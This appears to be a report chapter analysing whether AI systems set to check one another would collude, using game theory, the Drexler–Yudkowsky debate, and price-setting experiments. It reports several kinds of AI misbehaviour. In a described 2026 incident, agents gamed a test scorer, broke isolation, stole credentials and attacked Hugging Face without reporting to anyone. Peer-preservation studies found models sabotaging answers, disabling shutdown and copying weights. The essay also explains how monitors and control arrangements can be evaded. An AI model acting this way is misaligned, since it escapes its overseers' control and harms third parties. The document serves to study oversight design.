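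In the example where each system informs 10% of the time, *p* is 90%, so the expected value of staying silent is 100 × 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5 times the reward for informing, even though the plan has an 88% chance of failing. A system that only compared payoffs would therefore never inform. The 10% must come from something else, such as a mistake, a goal that the plan doesn't serve, or partly successful alignment. If every system only compares payoffs, there are two stable outcomes, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one happens. Either all of them stay silent because each expects silence from the rest, or all of them inform because each expects the others to.

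The model also assumes that people believe an informer. If officials dismiss half of all reports, each system's chance of exposing the plan falls to 5%, and the plan succeeds 36% of the time. The model further assumes that one report is enough. If officials act only when at least three systems object, the plan succeeds 68% of the time, because it no longer needs every system to collude. Such a rule reduces false alarms but gives up much of the protection against collusion.

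The payoffs are the hardest part to interpret. During training, a "reward" is a number that determines how the model changes. A fixed model in use doesn't change, so a high score has no effect on it, and it may not act to get one. The plan's success may also be worth nothing to it, in which case *V* is zero and it has no reason to collude. Much of the disagreement between Drexler and his critics is about whether very capable systems would have anything to gain from colluding.

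### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks that highly intelligent systems would find a way to cooperate. In the discussion of Drexler's post, he imagined 20 entities much smarter than people, all of which do better by cooperating with one another than by informing. Even if a human designer has made cooperation seem impossible, the entities will look for a way to get the result they prefer over the designer's, and may find one the designer never considered. In terms of the model, they all have a reason to raise *p*, and they are better at finding ways to do so than people are at blocking them.

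Yudkowsky argues that people can't simply join an agreement among superintelligent systems. The systems could coordinate by estimating how the others think, well enough though not with certainty, and cooperating with those that would cooperate in return. Humans can't reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence, so they can't tell which of its promises it would keep. Yudkowsky therefore expects the systems to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. If people did understand AI systems that well, he adds, they wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of 20 systems. They could negotiate with a single system or, better, build one that they knew would cooperate.

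One of his examples has two systems with unrelated goals. One designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the other checks the designs and secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, both gain without ever discussing it. Giving the systems different goals doesn't prevent such a deal, because both want resources and can divide them.

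Yudkowsky also objects that systems that check one another for deception have to think about minds, adversaries and deception, the subjects he would least like a dangerous system to master. He considers it less hopeless to build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts reasoning about minds. This partly resembles Drexler's own 2015 proposal for learners that know almost nothing about the world. Limiting what systems know is hard to combine with having them check one another, since a critic that knew nothing about deception would be easier to deceive.

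Drexler thinks that talk of 20 "entities" assumes too much. He sees intelligence as a capacity for performing tasks, and thinks a system can perform them at a superintelligent level without being a mind that has plans for the universe. He points to language models, whose basic training rewards them for predicting text. They can imitate agents with many different goals without necessarily having those goals. This reply was more persuasive in 2022 than it is now, because companies have since trained many models to pursue long tasks as agents. But pursuing an assigned task is still very different from having plans for the universe.

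Drexler's 2019 report also considers a worst case, in which every system has dangerous goals and can infer a great deal from very little information. Such systems would infer that others like them exist, but also that there are systems with different knowledge whose job is to catch them. They would correctly see that collusion is risky. This deters collusion only if those other systems really are different and really would report it. If the systems infer instead that all those meant to catch them want a share of the universe, their intelligence makes collusion easier.

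### Cooperation without trust

Systems can cooperate without liking or trusting one another. *On heterogeneous objectives* (Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with two agents that can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent interferes, it gains 1 and the would-be thief loses 2. It seems that neither agent should ever steal, because the other has an incentive to interfere.

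Now suppose the agents meet every day and remember what happened. Both steal, and neither interferes as long as the other has never interfered. Each then gets 1 a day. An agent that breaks this arrangement gets 2 that day, 1 from its own theft and 1 from interfering, but afterwards all stealing stops and it gets nothing. If each day is followed by another with probability *d*, keeping to the arrangement is worth

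1 + *d* + *d*² + ... = 1/(1 − *d*)

This is at least 2 whenever *d* is at least one half, so two selfish agents can keep stealing if they have at least an even chance of meeting again. Designers can remove this incentive by making each interaction the last, which is why Drexler wants single decisions by systems without memory.

But Christiano lists ways around that too. Agents that can make binding commitments can each promise to interfere only if the other does. Agents that can see each other's reasoning may be able to commit themselves by changing how they reason. Even agents that can't communicate may coordinate if each knows how the other thinks. After several fixes, he writes that he doesn't know whether more loopholes remain.

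Copies of an AI system reason in the same way, which can help them cooperate. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one common version, both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same input must make the same choice, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each. The copies will cooperate if they take this into account, but they will defect if each treats the other's choice as already fixed. Philosophers disagree about which way of deciding is rational, and developers don't know how to guarantee that a trained model uses one rather than the other.

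Critics could cooperate by keeping quiet about one another's deceptions. But real instances of a model don't behave identically, since they get different inputs and their outputs usually involve some randomness. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), most of the literature concerns exact copies and discusses cooperation between similar but not identical agents only informally. That leaves open how similar two critics must be before one can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's.

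Drexler accepts that copies of a system will "collude" at least in the trivial sense of giving the same deceptive answer to the same question. He suggests treating several copies as one source of information and using different systems for opposed roles, such as designer and tester. He thinks some restrictions still work on copies. Copies that can't communicate can't coordinate on anything they learned separately, and auditors can rerun a copy from a saved state to see what it does when circumstances change.

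Systems that aren't copies could cooperate by reading each other's code. Game theorists study this in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before choosing. Two programs are in a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate, and neither player gains by switching. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes both programs defect.

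Other programs respond to their opponent's behaviour rather than the exact text of its code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Another program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action. Each simulated program may start a simulation of its own, and the 5% chance of cooperating outright is what ends the chain. With two players, this happens after about 20 levels on average. With three, each program simulates two others, so each simulation starts an average of 1.9 more, and the expected number of simulations nearly doubles at each level. Larger groups therefore need a more elaborate method.

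These results support Yudkowsky's claim that strangers could cooperate in a single encounter, but they don't show that intelligent systems must do so. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that any equilibrium of the ordinary game is still an equilibrium when programs can read each other, because each player can submit a program that always takes the same action. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium. Yudkowsky must also assume that the systems would settle on the outcome they all prefer. That assumption seems reasonable for systems that understand one another well, but much less so for critics that don't know who else is involved.

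A language model's reasoning is also harder to read than a short program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that inspected one another and reached approximate program equilibria, but those programs were ordinary code. The models consist of billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to tell reliably from those numbers whether a model will keep a promise. A future system might learn to. The ministry could make this harder by never giving a critic access to the proposer's network, although a critic made from the same base model would in effect already have a copy.

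### Who has to prove what

Drexler and Christiano both object that people dismiss arrangements of many systems without a proper argument that collusion is inevitable. Christiano wrote in 2015 that the case for inevitable collusion rested on many unstated assumptions, which he could assess only if somebody set them out. Drexler was still asking for such an argument in 2022. He claims that some arrangements resist collusion. To refute this, his opponents would have to show that every arrangement fails, which he thinks calls for something like a theorem. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should expect a formal proof. He agreed that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would inform on one another, but doubted that people could find such a set with current training methods.

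Drexler is right that a researcher who wants to rule out the whole approach needs an argument that covers every version of it. But the ministry has to decide about one particular set of critics, and knowing that some other set would be safe doesn't help it. A forum commenter made much the same complaint, that people choosing what to work on need to know which approaches will probably succeed. For an actual deployment, then, the designer has to show that the conditions hold.

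Christiano's essay also gives a positive reason to doubt collusion, based on how developers train models. Suppose a critic receives a series of plans *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on, and *L*(*f*, *B*) is the penalty that critic *f* gets for its verdict on plan *B*. Training changes the critic a little after each plan, so *f*ᵢ is the version that judges plan *i*. Under certain mathematical conditions, standard training ensures that, for any fixed alternative critic *g*,

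Σ *L*(*f*ᵢ, *B*ᵢ) ≤ Σ *L*(*g*, *B*ᵢ) + *R*

where the extra term *R* grows more slowly than the number of plans, so its average per plan shrinks towards zero. In other words, the trained critic does about as well as any alternative would have done on the same plans.

Because the critic and the alternative are compared on the same plans, this process does not reward a critic for getting one verdict wrong to influence later ones. Suppose a critic overlooks a fault today so that proposers will send it easier plans tomorrow. The alternative is judged on those easier plans too, so the critic gets no credit for bringing them about. The alternative would also have caught today's fault, so it scores better, and training pushes the critic towards catching faults.

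The mathematical conditions include *convexity*, which roughly means that training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Neural networks don't satisfy it. Christiano also recognised that training might produce a system with its own goals that reasons about how to achieve them, in which case the guarantee for the training process wouldn't cover what the system does. In 2015, he saw little reason to expect this. He also limited his argument to systems trained to judge or act one step at a time. He broadly agreed that people shouldn't rely on conflict between several agents with long-term goals, because the agents may settle on a compromise among themselves. The agents of 2026 work over many steps, and training that rewards the result of a whole task can reward an early sacrifice. His argument therefore applies better to the ministry's critics than to its executing agents.

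He also suggests that designers use what influence they have over how a system makes decisions to try to avoid methods that favour cooperation between copies. They can also look for situations in which their systems would collude and train them not to, although he admits that people may struggle to construct situations convincing enough for a sophisticated learner and would need help from other AI systems.

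### Why opposed rewards may not mean opposed goals

Debate is a *zero-sum* game because its rewards are exactly opposed. If the debaters care only about these rewards, they can't both gain from a deal.

Rivals are not necessarily in such a game. One participant in the forum discussion argued that two AI systems with different long-term ambitions would be strict opponents, because only one can end up controlling the universe. Another replied that this overlooks the outcome in which people stop both. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the value to system A, then to system B.

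| Outcome | Rivals | Exact opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A gets everything | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| B gets everything | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| People stop both | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The two cooperate against people, then toss a coin | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

Rival AI systems can collude if each prefers an even chance of getting what it wants to being stopped by people. They can cooperate against people first and settle their own conflict later. Systems with exactly opposed goals gain nothing from such a deal, because each dislikes the other's success as much as it values its own.

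Yudkowsky accepts that two systems with exactly opposite goals might inform on each other. But he thinks that building them would take much more control over AI goals than anyone has, and that trying would be dangerous. The participant who had described rivals as strict opponents replied that reversing a goal is mathematically easy, since a developer can put a minus sign in front of the reward. That does reverse the reward, but the trained systems won't necessarily want opposite things. For example, training might leave both debaters with some wish to avoid being replaced, which would give them a shared interest whichever of them wins.

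Christiano suggests aiming for goals that are nearly opposed. Two debaters might still find a way for both to score highly, perhaps by changing the conditions of the game. But if most of what helps one hurts the other, they have few such opportunities, and the designers can concentrate on removing them. In the ministry's case, the debaters must have no access to the system that records their scores.

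### Rewarding the first informer

Competition authorities break up cartels by offering leniency to members that confess. In the European trucks cartel, described by Idowu and colleagues, the manufacturer MAN received full immunity for revealing the cartel's existence and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. Other members received smaller reductions, depending on when and how much they cooperated. The European Commission's fines totalled €2.93 billion. Only the first member to confess gets full immunity, so each has to worry that another will confess first.

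The penalty for the others is an important part of this. In the model of silence, suppose a system that stays silent loses 100 if somebody else informs, perhaps because people stop using it. With a plan worth 100 and a reward of 1 for informing, silence now pays only if

100*p*¹⁹ − 100(1 − *p*¹⁹) > 1

which requires *p* to be above about 96.5%, compared with 78.5% before. At 90%, where silence used to be worth 13.5, it now has an expected value of about −73. The reward hasn't changed, but informing has become much the safer choice.

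The scheme can sometimes work without any payment. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee for programs that set prices. The authority promises extra revenue to the first program that cuts its price, but only if the others then cut theirs to punish it. Retaliation therefore no longer deters a program from breaking the cartel. If all the programs take this into account, prices fall at once, and the authority never has to pay because there is no cartel left to defend.

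Human informers often act for reasons other than money. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which concerns people who report wrongdoing at AI companies, found that financial incentives played a part in 27% of its cases, although rewards were rarely available. It recommends paying informers a share of the resulting penalty, as American financial regulators do at rates of 10–30%. Similarly, a partly aligned AI critic might report a dangerous plan without any reward, and its willingness to do so could matter more than the size of the bounty.

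Idowu and colleagues warn that if AI systems are rewarded for informing on each other, they may file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. People can discourage false reports with a penalty, but the less reliably they can check reports, the larger the penalty must be. If a false report has a 5% chance of passing the check, a penalty of just over a nineteenth of the reward makes lying unprofitable. If the chance is 50%, the penalty has to exceed the reward.

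The ministry would therefore do better to reward evidence of faults than accusations. Anyone with the drawings can check whether two rooms share a duct, but it is far harder to verify that critic 3 is protecting proposer 5, and an untrusted system could make that accusation to get rid of an honest critic. Idowu and colleagues also raise the difficulty that systems may collude without any concept of colluding. Rewarding evidence of faults still works in that case, because a critic can report a shared duct without recognising a conspiracy.

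Some of Drexler's conditions interfere with leniency. Systems need a private way to inform the officials, so the limits on communication must allow one. A future reward or penalty also gives no obvious incentive to an instance that will never run again. Clearing an instance's memory prevents other systems from returning its favours, but it also weakens the officials' promises. Developers can still reward informing during training, so that the system tends to inform later without expecting anything in return. The scheme then depends on whether that training worked, which is an alignment question.

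### The premises that decide the dispute

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple is convinced by Drexler's argument that people can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and a large ensemble of systems. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained two-player game, such as debate, collusion probably approaches certainty as the players become superintelligent.

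The model of silence supports the distinction. If a plan is worth 100 times the reward for informing, two systems will stay silent when each thinks the other is at least 1% likely to do the same. With 100 systems, each must think every other system is at least 95.5% likely to stay silent. But the larger number helps only if the systems decide separately, and 100 copies that think alike could act more like one system than 100. Dalrymple also favours giving AI systems jobs in which their cleverness affects how quickly an answer arrives but not whether it is correct. One such job is searching for proofs that a proof checker then tests, since colluding systems could waste time but couldn't get a false theorem accepted.

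The dispute is partly about whether capable systems will have lasting goals that successful collusion would serve. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to a critic with no aim beyond its present task, because collusion would offer no joint gain. Christiano's analysis of training gives some reason to expect systems that answer single questions to lack lasting goals, and less reason to expect this of agents trained on long projects.

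If the systems do have such goals, collusion depends on whether they can predict one another well enough to rely on each other's silence. Drexler thinks that designers can prevent this by keeping the systems different and ignorant enough. Yudkowsky thinks that greater intelligence will defeat the designers' precautions, though he accepts that people might keep weaker systems from cooperating. His remaining worry in that case is that somebody else will build stronger ones. Neither has proved his view, and each could be right about a different level of ability. Experiments can test Drexler's conditions on existing systems, but they can't show that the conditions will still hold for systems that understand the arrangement better than its designers do.

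Drexler's argument also works only if one honest report is enough, and that depends on the officials as much as on the AI systems. If the ministry rents all its critics from one developer, lets them share notes, and ignores any objection raised by fewer than three of them, it gives up most of the conditions his argument relies on.

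## What AI systems have done when they could collude

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them colluded without human direction. They found a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

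The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

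### The Hugging Face incident

Each task named a program and a known weakness in it, and the agent had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness did not give access to the string. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so most agents looking for help had a task that no model had solved.

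The agents used the shared channel as a message board. One asked for help there on the evening of 8 July, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the right string for any task without doing the task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. They therefore started joint projects to mislead the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their strings and received full marks before the attack began.

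The agents divided the work. One sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. An agent with little of its computing budget left passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. But the group was far from perfectly organised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that another kept blocking its work and ignored requests to pause.

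Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. This rate doesn't apply to agents in general. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents ever used the board. Many of the others may never have found it, and those that did had usually been looking for a way to cheat.

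Some agents risked their own tasks for the group by running experiments that could reveal something about the scorer but might leave them unable to finish. Other agents recruited volunteers who had little budget left, and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer tried to delay for two hours after promising to take part, and another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would save hundreds of others.

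The volunteers often sacrificed less than it appears, because many believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". Another agent prepared a risky experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit.

### Who refused and who told people

Neither the investigators nor OpenAI counted every refusal, but they described several kinds of objection.

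| What agents did | How many |
|---|---|
| Refused to take part in the attack | One agent, according to Wijk and colleagues; "some", according to OpenAI |
| Took part but avoided deleting or restarting machines | One described case |
| Objected to a particular tactic | A few cases, including a veto on emailing the owner of a dataset |
| Acted to stop a transfer of private data | "Some", according to OpenAI |
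| Considered telling people | 3 to 6 |
| Told people | None found |

These objections could be limited to a single step of the attack. One agent proposed writing to a dataset's owner from a hacked system to ask for access, and invited the others to object. Another replied that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person, and the first agent dropped the idea. But the agent that objected used the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials for the attack.

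The complete absence of reports to humans is striking. Suppose each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 0.5% chance of telling someone. The chance that nobody would have heard from any of them is

0.995⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

So either the chance of informing was even lower, or the agents were not deciding independently. There is good reason to think they weren't, since Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model and the other 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The silence of 700 agents is therefore fairly strong evidence of how two models behave under these circumstances, but very little evidence of how 700 different systems would behave.

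The circumstances also discouraged the agents from reporting. Some considered it but decided it wasn't their task. Others saw no way to do it, and one observed that there was "no user" to notify. None of them tried to find a way. A few raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board instead. A critic working for the health ministry would have an official channel for reports and instructions to use it, so its silence would be much more worrying than theirs.

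### How far the evidence can be trusted

Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, too much for the investigators to read themselves, so they had instances of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The instances wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. This meant the investigators depended on one of the two models they were investigating, and they say they cannot rule out that it lied to them. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have caught any.

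The investigators did notice that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to some software, with an innocent description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it wrote that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The second opinion was further from the investigators' view than the first, which is a risk in using similar systems to check one another.

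The unreliability affects some findings more than others. Simple text searches produced the message counts, and Hugging Face discovered the attack independently. The figures for motives and for agents that considered telling people depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading. If it was protecting the other agents, it had more reason to exaggerate their good behaviour than to hide it, so it is unlikely to have hidden a case in which an agent told people. For the same reason, its finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people deserves more suspicion. Agents had also falsified small sections of about 7% of the transcripts to test ways of misleading the scorer.

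OpenAI had some control over the investigation too. It set the dates the investigators could cover, agreed with them on a list of seven questions, and could remove information that was not already public. The investigators say these removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack, so they could not repeat the episode under different conditions to see which ones mattered.

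Yet GPT-5.6 Sol did report a great deal of misconduct by agents, including instances of itself, once reporting was its job. OpenAI also has automated monitors that read agents' reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour, but they were not running on this test. OpenAI estimated afterwards that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These results are some evidence that a model will expose others when people assign it to look for wrongdoing, but they don't show how much it would leave out.

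### Why the agents cooperated

Most of the agents had the same problem, and a trick that fooled the scorer for one would probably work for the rest. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The model classified 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It classified 25 as following an assignment and 21 as trying to help their peers or strengthen the group. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

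Shared interest explains a lot of this. Nobody had offered the agents a reward for informing, and in the simple model of silence, an agent with no such reward does better by keeping quiet whenever the plan has any chance of succeeding.

But agents often shared discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no agents that took from the group without doing their share of the work. Agents rarely traded favours explicitly. Their cooperation looks more like a habit of teamwork than a series of bargains.

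OpenAI may have taught the agents that habit. One of its researchers told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. The investigators had no mandate to look into this. In its own analysis, OpenAI says it trains its leading models to split up a job and exchange information through an official tool. It believes the models carried this behaviour over to situations without the tool. In rare cases during training, agents found improvised ways to communicate, and training then reinforced this. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

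OpenAI's agents trained on long tasks, which Christiano's reassuring analysis of training doesn't cover. If unauthorised help from another agent raises an agent's score, training can reward it for seeking that help. A developer can therefore train models to collude without intending to.

The agents were also poor at telling who had the right to give them orders. One agent recognised that nobody had authorised an attack on Hugging Face, and it stopped. Another then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Others were encouraged by what their peers were doing. One wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope but added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

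The agents of July 2026 cooperated much more crudely than the superintelligent systems Yudkowsky described. They mostly assumed that the others were acting in good faith. They became more careful after one accidentally impersonated another, and at least 19 adopted a method of proving who had written a message. But one agent seems to have relied on such a proof without checking it.

OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July as a side effect of repairs to its systems, but by 8 July new agents had set up others. They did not need to remember the old board, because the model they came from was inclined to look for such a channel and use it. Clearing memories may still stop systems from returning favours, but it does not remove a tendency that every new instance inherits from its training.

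Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was "not so surprised" that the agents had colluded. He sees collaboration between agents as an industry trend, and his own company's site has spaces where people can send their agents to work with others through a shared message board. Customers want agents that cooperate readily, but a ministry that rents such a model as a critic gets a system trained for teamwork when the job requires suspicion. OpenAI says it is now creating training exercises to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

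### Protecting another model from shutdown

A critic might also shield another system without any agreement between them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studied whether a model would act to save another from being switched off. The researchers told each model about another AI system and its past behaviour, but never asked the model to protect it.

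Researchers tested eight models from six developers: OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and three Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. All eight showed some form of *peer-preservation*, the paper's term for acting to protect another model from being shut down. The models deliberately put errors in their answers, disabled shutdown procedures, or pretended to comply when they expected to be monitored. Some tried to copy the other model's weights to an outside server.

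The highest rate was 99%, which doesn't show how often a typical model protects a peer. The models protected peers that had been cooperative more often, but they also protected some that they recognised as uncooperative. Past dealings therefore strengthen the behaviour but aren't its only cause. The models also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, ran a separate experiment with four models. Each made decisions about its own shutdown with no mention of a peer, its own shutdown with a peer present, and the shutdown of a peer. Mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance.

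Some of Yang's models worked around the instruction ("strategic override"), some refused on principle ("normative refusal"), and some did as they were told ("full compliance"). These results were less uniform than those for the eight models, but the two studies used different scenarios and had only Gemini 3 Flash in common.

If a critic openly refuses to assess a plan because a bad report might lead to another system's shutdown, the ministry's officials can ask a different critic, but if it gives the plan a higher score than it deserves, they may never find out. Yang lists inflated scores among the ways models have protected one another, and warns that AI monitors may not remain neutral.

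One objection is that the scenarios are artificial. Language models are trained on many stories about machines that rescue other machines, and a prompt that mentions a peer and a shutdown may lead them to act out such a story. Yang's figures provide some support for this objection. If a peer's presence changes a model's behaviour by 81 percentage points, other details of the set-up may also change it a great deal, so the measured rates are not a reliable guide to rates in an ordinary workplace.

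A critic that passes a dangerous ventilation plan does the same damage whether it is playing a loyal colleague or has a lasting wish to protect its peers. The agents in the July incident also helped one another even though nobody had written a story for them about loyalty. The role-play objection is a good reason to doubt the exact percentages, but not to assume that a real critic would be impartial.

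Some models may have resisted because they treated shutting down any working system as harmful. Researchers could test this by replacing the peer with an ordinary program or database that people wanted to delete. If models protected it just as often, the explanation would be general caution about destroying things. That caution would still be a problem for people who want to switch something off, but it wouldn't show special loyalty between AI systems.

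Peer-preservation gets around several precautions against collusion because one system can do it alone, without messages, a bargain or any expectation of a returned favour. The ministry can still weaken it by not letting a critic know which system wrote a plan, what dealings the two have had before, or what happens to systems that write bad plans. The critic may guess that another AI system wrote the plan, however, and these two experiments don't show how much that guess alone would affect its verdict.

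### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

The oldest experiments on collusion between AI systems studied pricing. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement, usually because each expects the others to respond to a price cut.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not send messages. Each saw the recent prices and learned from its own profits, over hundreds of thousands of rounds. To measure collusion, the economists compared the sellers' average profit π with two benchmarks, the profit under full competition (π_c) and the profit if the sellers acted as a single monopoly (π_m):

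Δ = (π − π_c) / (π_m − π_c)

The measure Δ is 0 for full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. With two sellers, it was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. In the main version of the experiment, Δ fell from about 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, so adding sellers weakened the collusion but did not end it.

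Language models do not need such long practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models set prices in a similar market. The models quickly set prices above the competitive level, although their instructions didn't tell them to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially changed how high the prices went. The researchers also found signs that the models held back from price cuts to avoid a price war.

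Stephanie Assad and colleagues also found some evidence in a real market, studying petrol stations in Germany after pricing software became widely available there. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. The economists inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in how they set prices, so the finding is less direct than an experiment.

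These results are a practical problem for the agency architecture, in which executing agents compete to do the work on budget. If four agents repeatedly bid for the vaccine plant's orders and can see each other's past bids, they may learn to keep all the bids high. The ministry would then receive four quotations with little real competition between them. The remedies are much the same as those for human cartels. The ministry can use sealed bids and avoid publishing any record that lets one bidder punish another. Large orders at irregular intervals also help, because a bidder gains more by undercutting the others and they must wait longer to retaliate.

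The pricing programs colluded through prices that anyone could read. In other experiments, language models could sometimes hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, so people who read everything the models write may still miss an agreement.

### How the cases compare with the conditions

This table compares the three kinds of case with Drexler's conditions, marking whether each circumstance helps or hinders collusion.

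| Circumstance | Hugging Face incident | Peer-preservation | Price experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | About 1,200: hinders | One system acts alone: helps | Two to four in the simulations: helps |
| Effect of one informer | A report could have ended the attack, but agents saw no way to make one: mixed | No other AI system has to stay silent: helps | One price cut breaks the arrangement, but rivals punish it: mixed |
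| Similarity | About 95% of attackers came from one model: helps | All eight models did it: unclear | Sellers used the same method and all sought profit: helps |
| Communication | Forbidden, but open in practice: helps | Not needed | No messages, but visible prices: mixed |
| Repetition | Five days of shared notes and requests: helps | The model knew about past dealings: helps | Many rounds with the same rivals: helps |
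| Common knowledge | Agents told one another their aims and discoveries: helps | The model knew about its peer: helps a little | The simple programs needed none |

None of these cases refutes Drexler's proposal, because in all three kinds of case most of the conditions he lists favoured collusion, and his list would have led us to expect trouble. The OpenAI agents had nearly identical goals, and nobody had given them the job of checking one another or a channel for reports. Only their number clearly worked against collusion, and it made little difference because nearly all of them came from one model.

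The incident counts against the easier versions of Drexler's argument. Isolation is one of his conditions, and the agents defeated OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. Drexler writes about communication as something that designers arrange, but when the systems are good at finding weaknesses in software, designers also have to defend that arrangement against them. This may get harder as the systems improve. Yudkowsky predicted that sufficiently intelligent systems would find a way past their designers' precautions, and these agents got past one while far from superintelligent. However, OpenAI was running the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products.

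The agents also collected credentials and took control of other people's machines, which was surprising because they had a single, well-defined task and a limited budget. Bounded tasks like this are supposed to give a system little reason to seek power. But an agent that won't give up has no natural point at which to stop working on an impossible task, so the bounds did little to restrain these agents. The ministry can reduce this risk by accepting "this can't be done" as an answer from an agent asked to buy six tanks by March. OpenAI has drawn a similar lesson and now plans to reward models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

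The incident also weakens the hope that systems without long-term ambitions will have no reason to collude. These agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and that was enough to make them collude when they faced a common obstacle and were willing to help one another.

In the known cases, the conditions mostly favoured collusion, and collusion happened. This agrees with Drexler's list but doesn't show that reversing the conditions would prevent collusion, so the central claim remains untested. A fair test would give critics from several developers plans containing faults that people had planted. The critics would have no contact with one another, no memory of earlier plans, and an easy way to report what they found. Researchers could then relax one condition at a time, for example by telling a critic that it shares a base model with the plan's author, or that a bad report would get the author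 shut down. They would need to check separately that each critic could recognise the fault, because a critic that misses it looks the same as one that keeps quiet.

Reporting misconduct helps only if someone acts on the report. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response to a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what it meant, and tests resumed within days. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

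## Harm from interaction when nobody colludes

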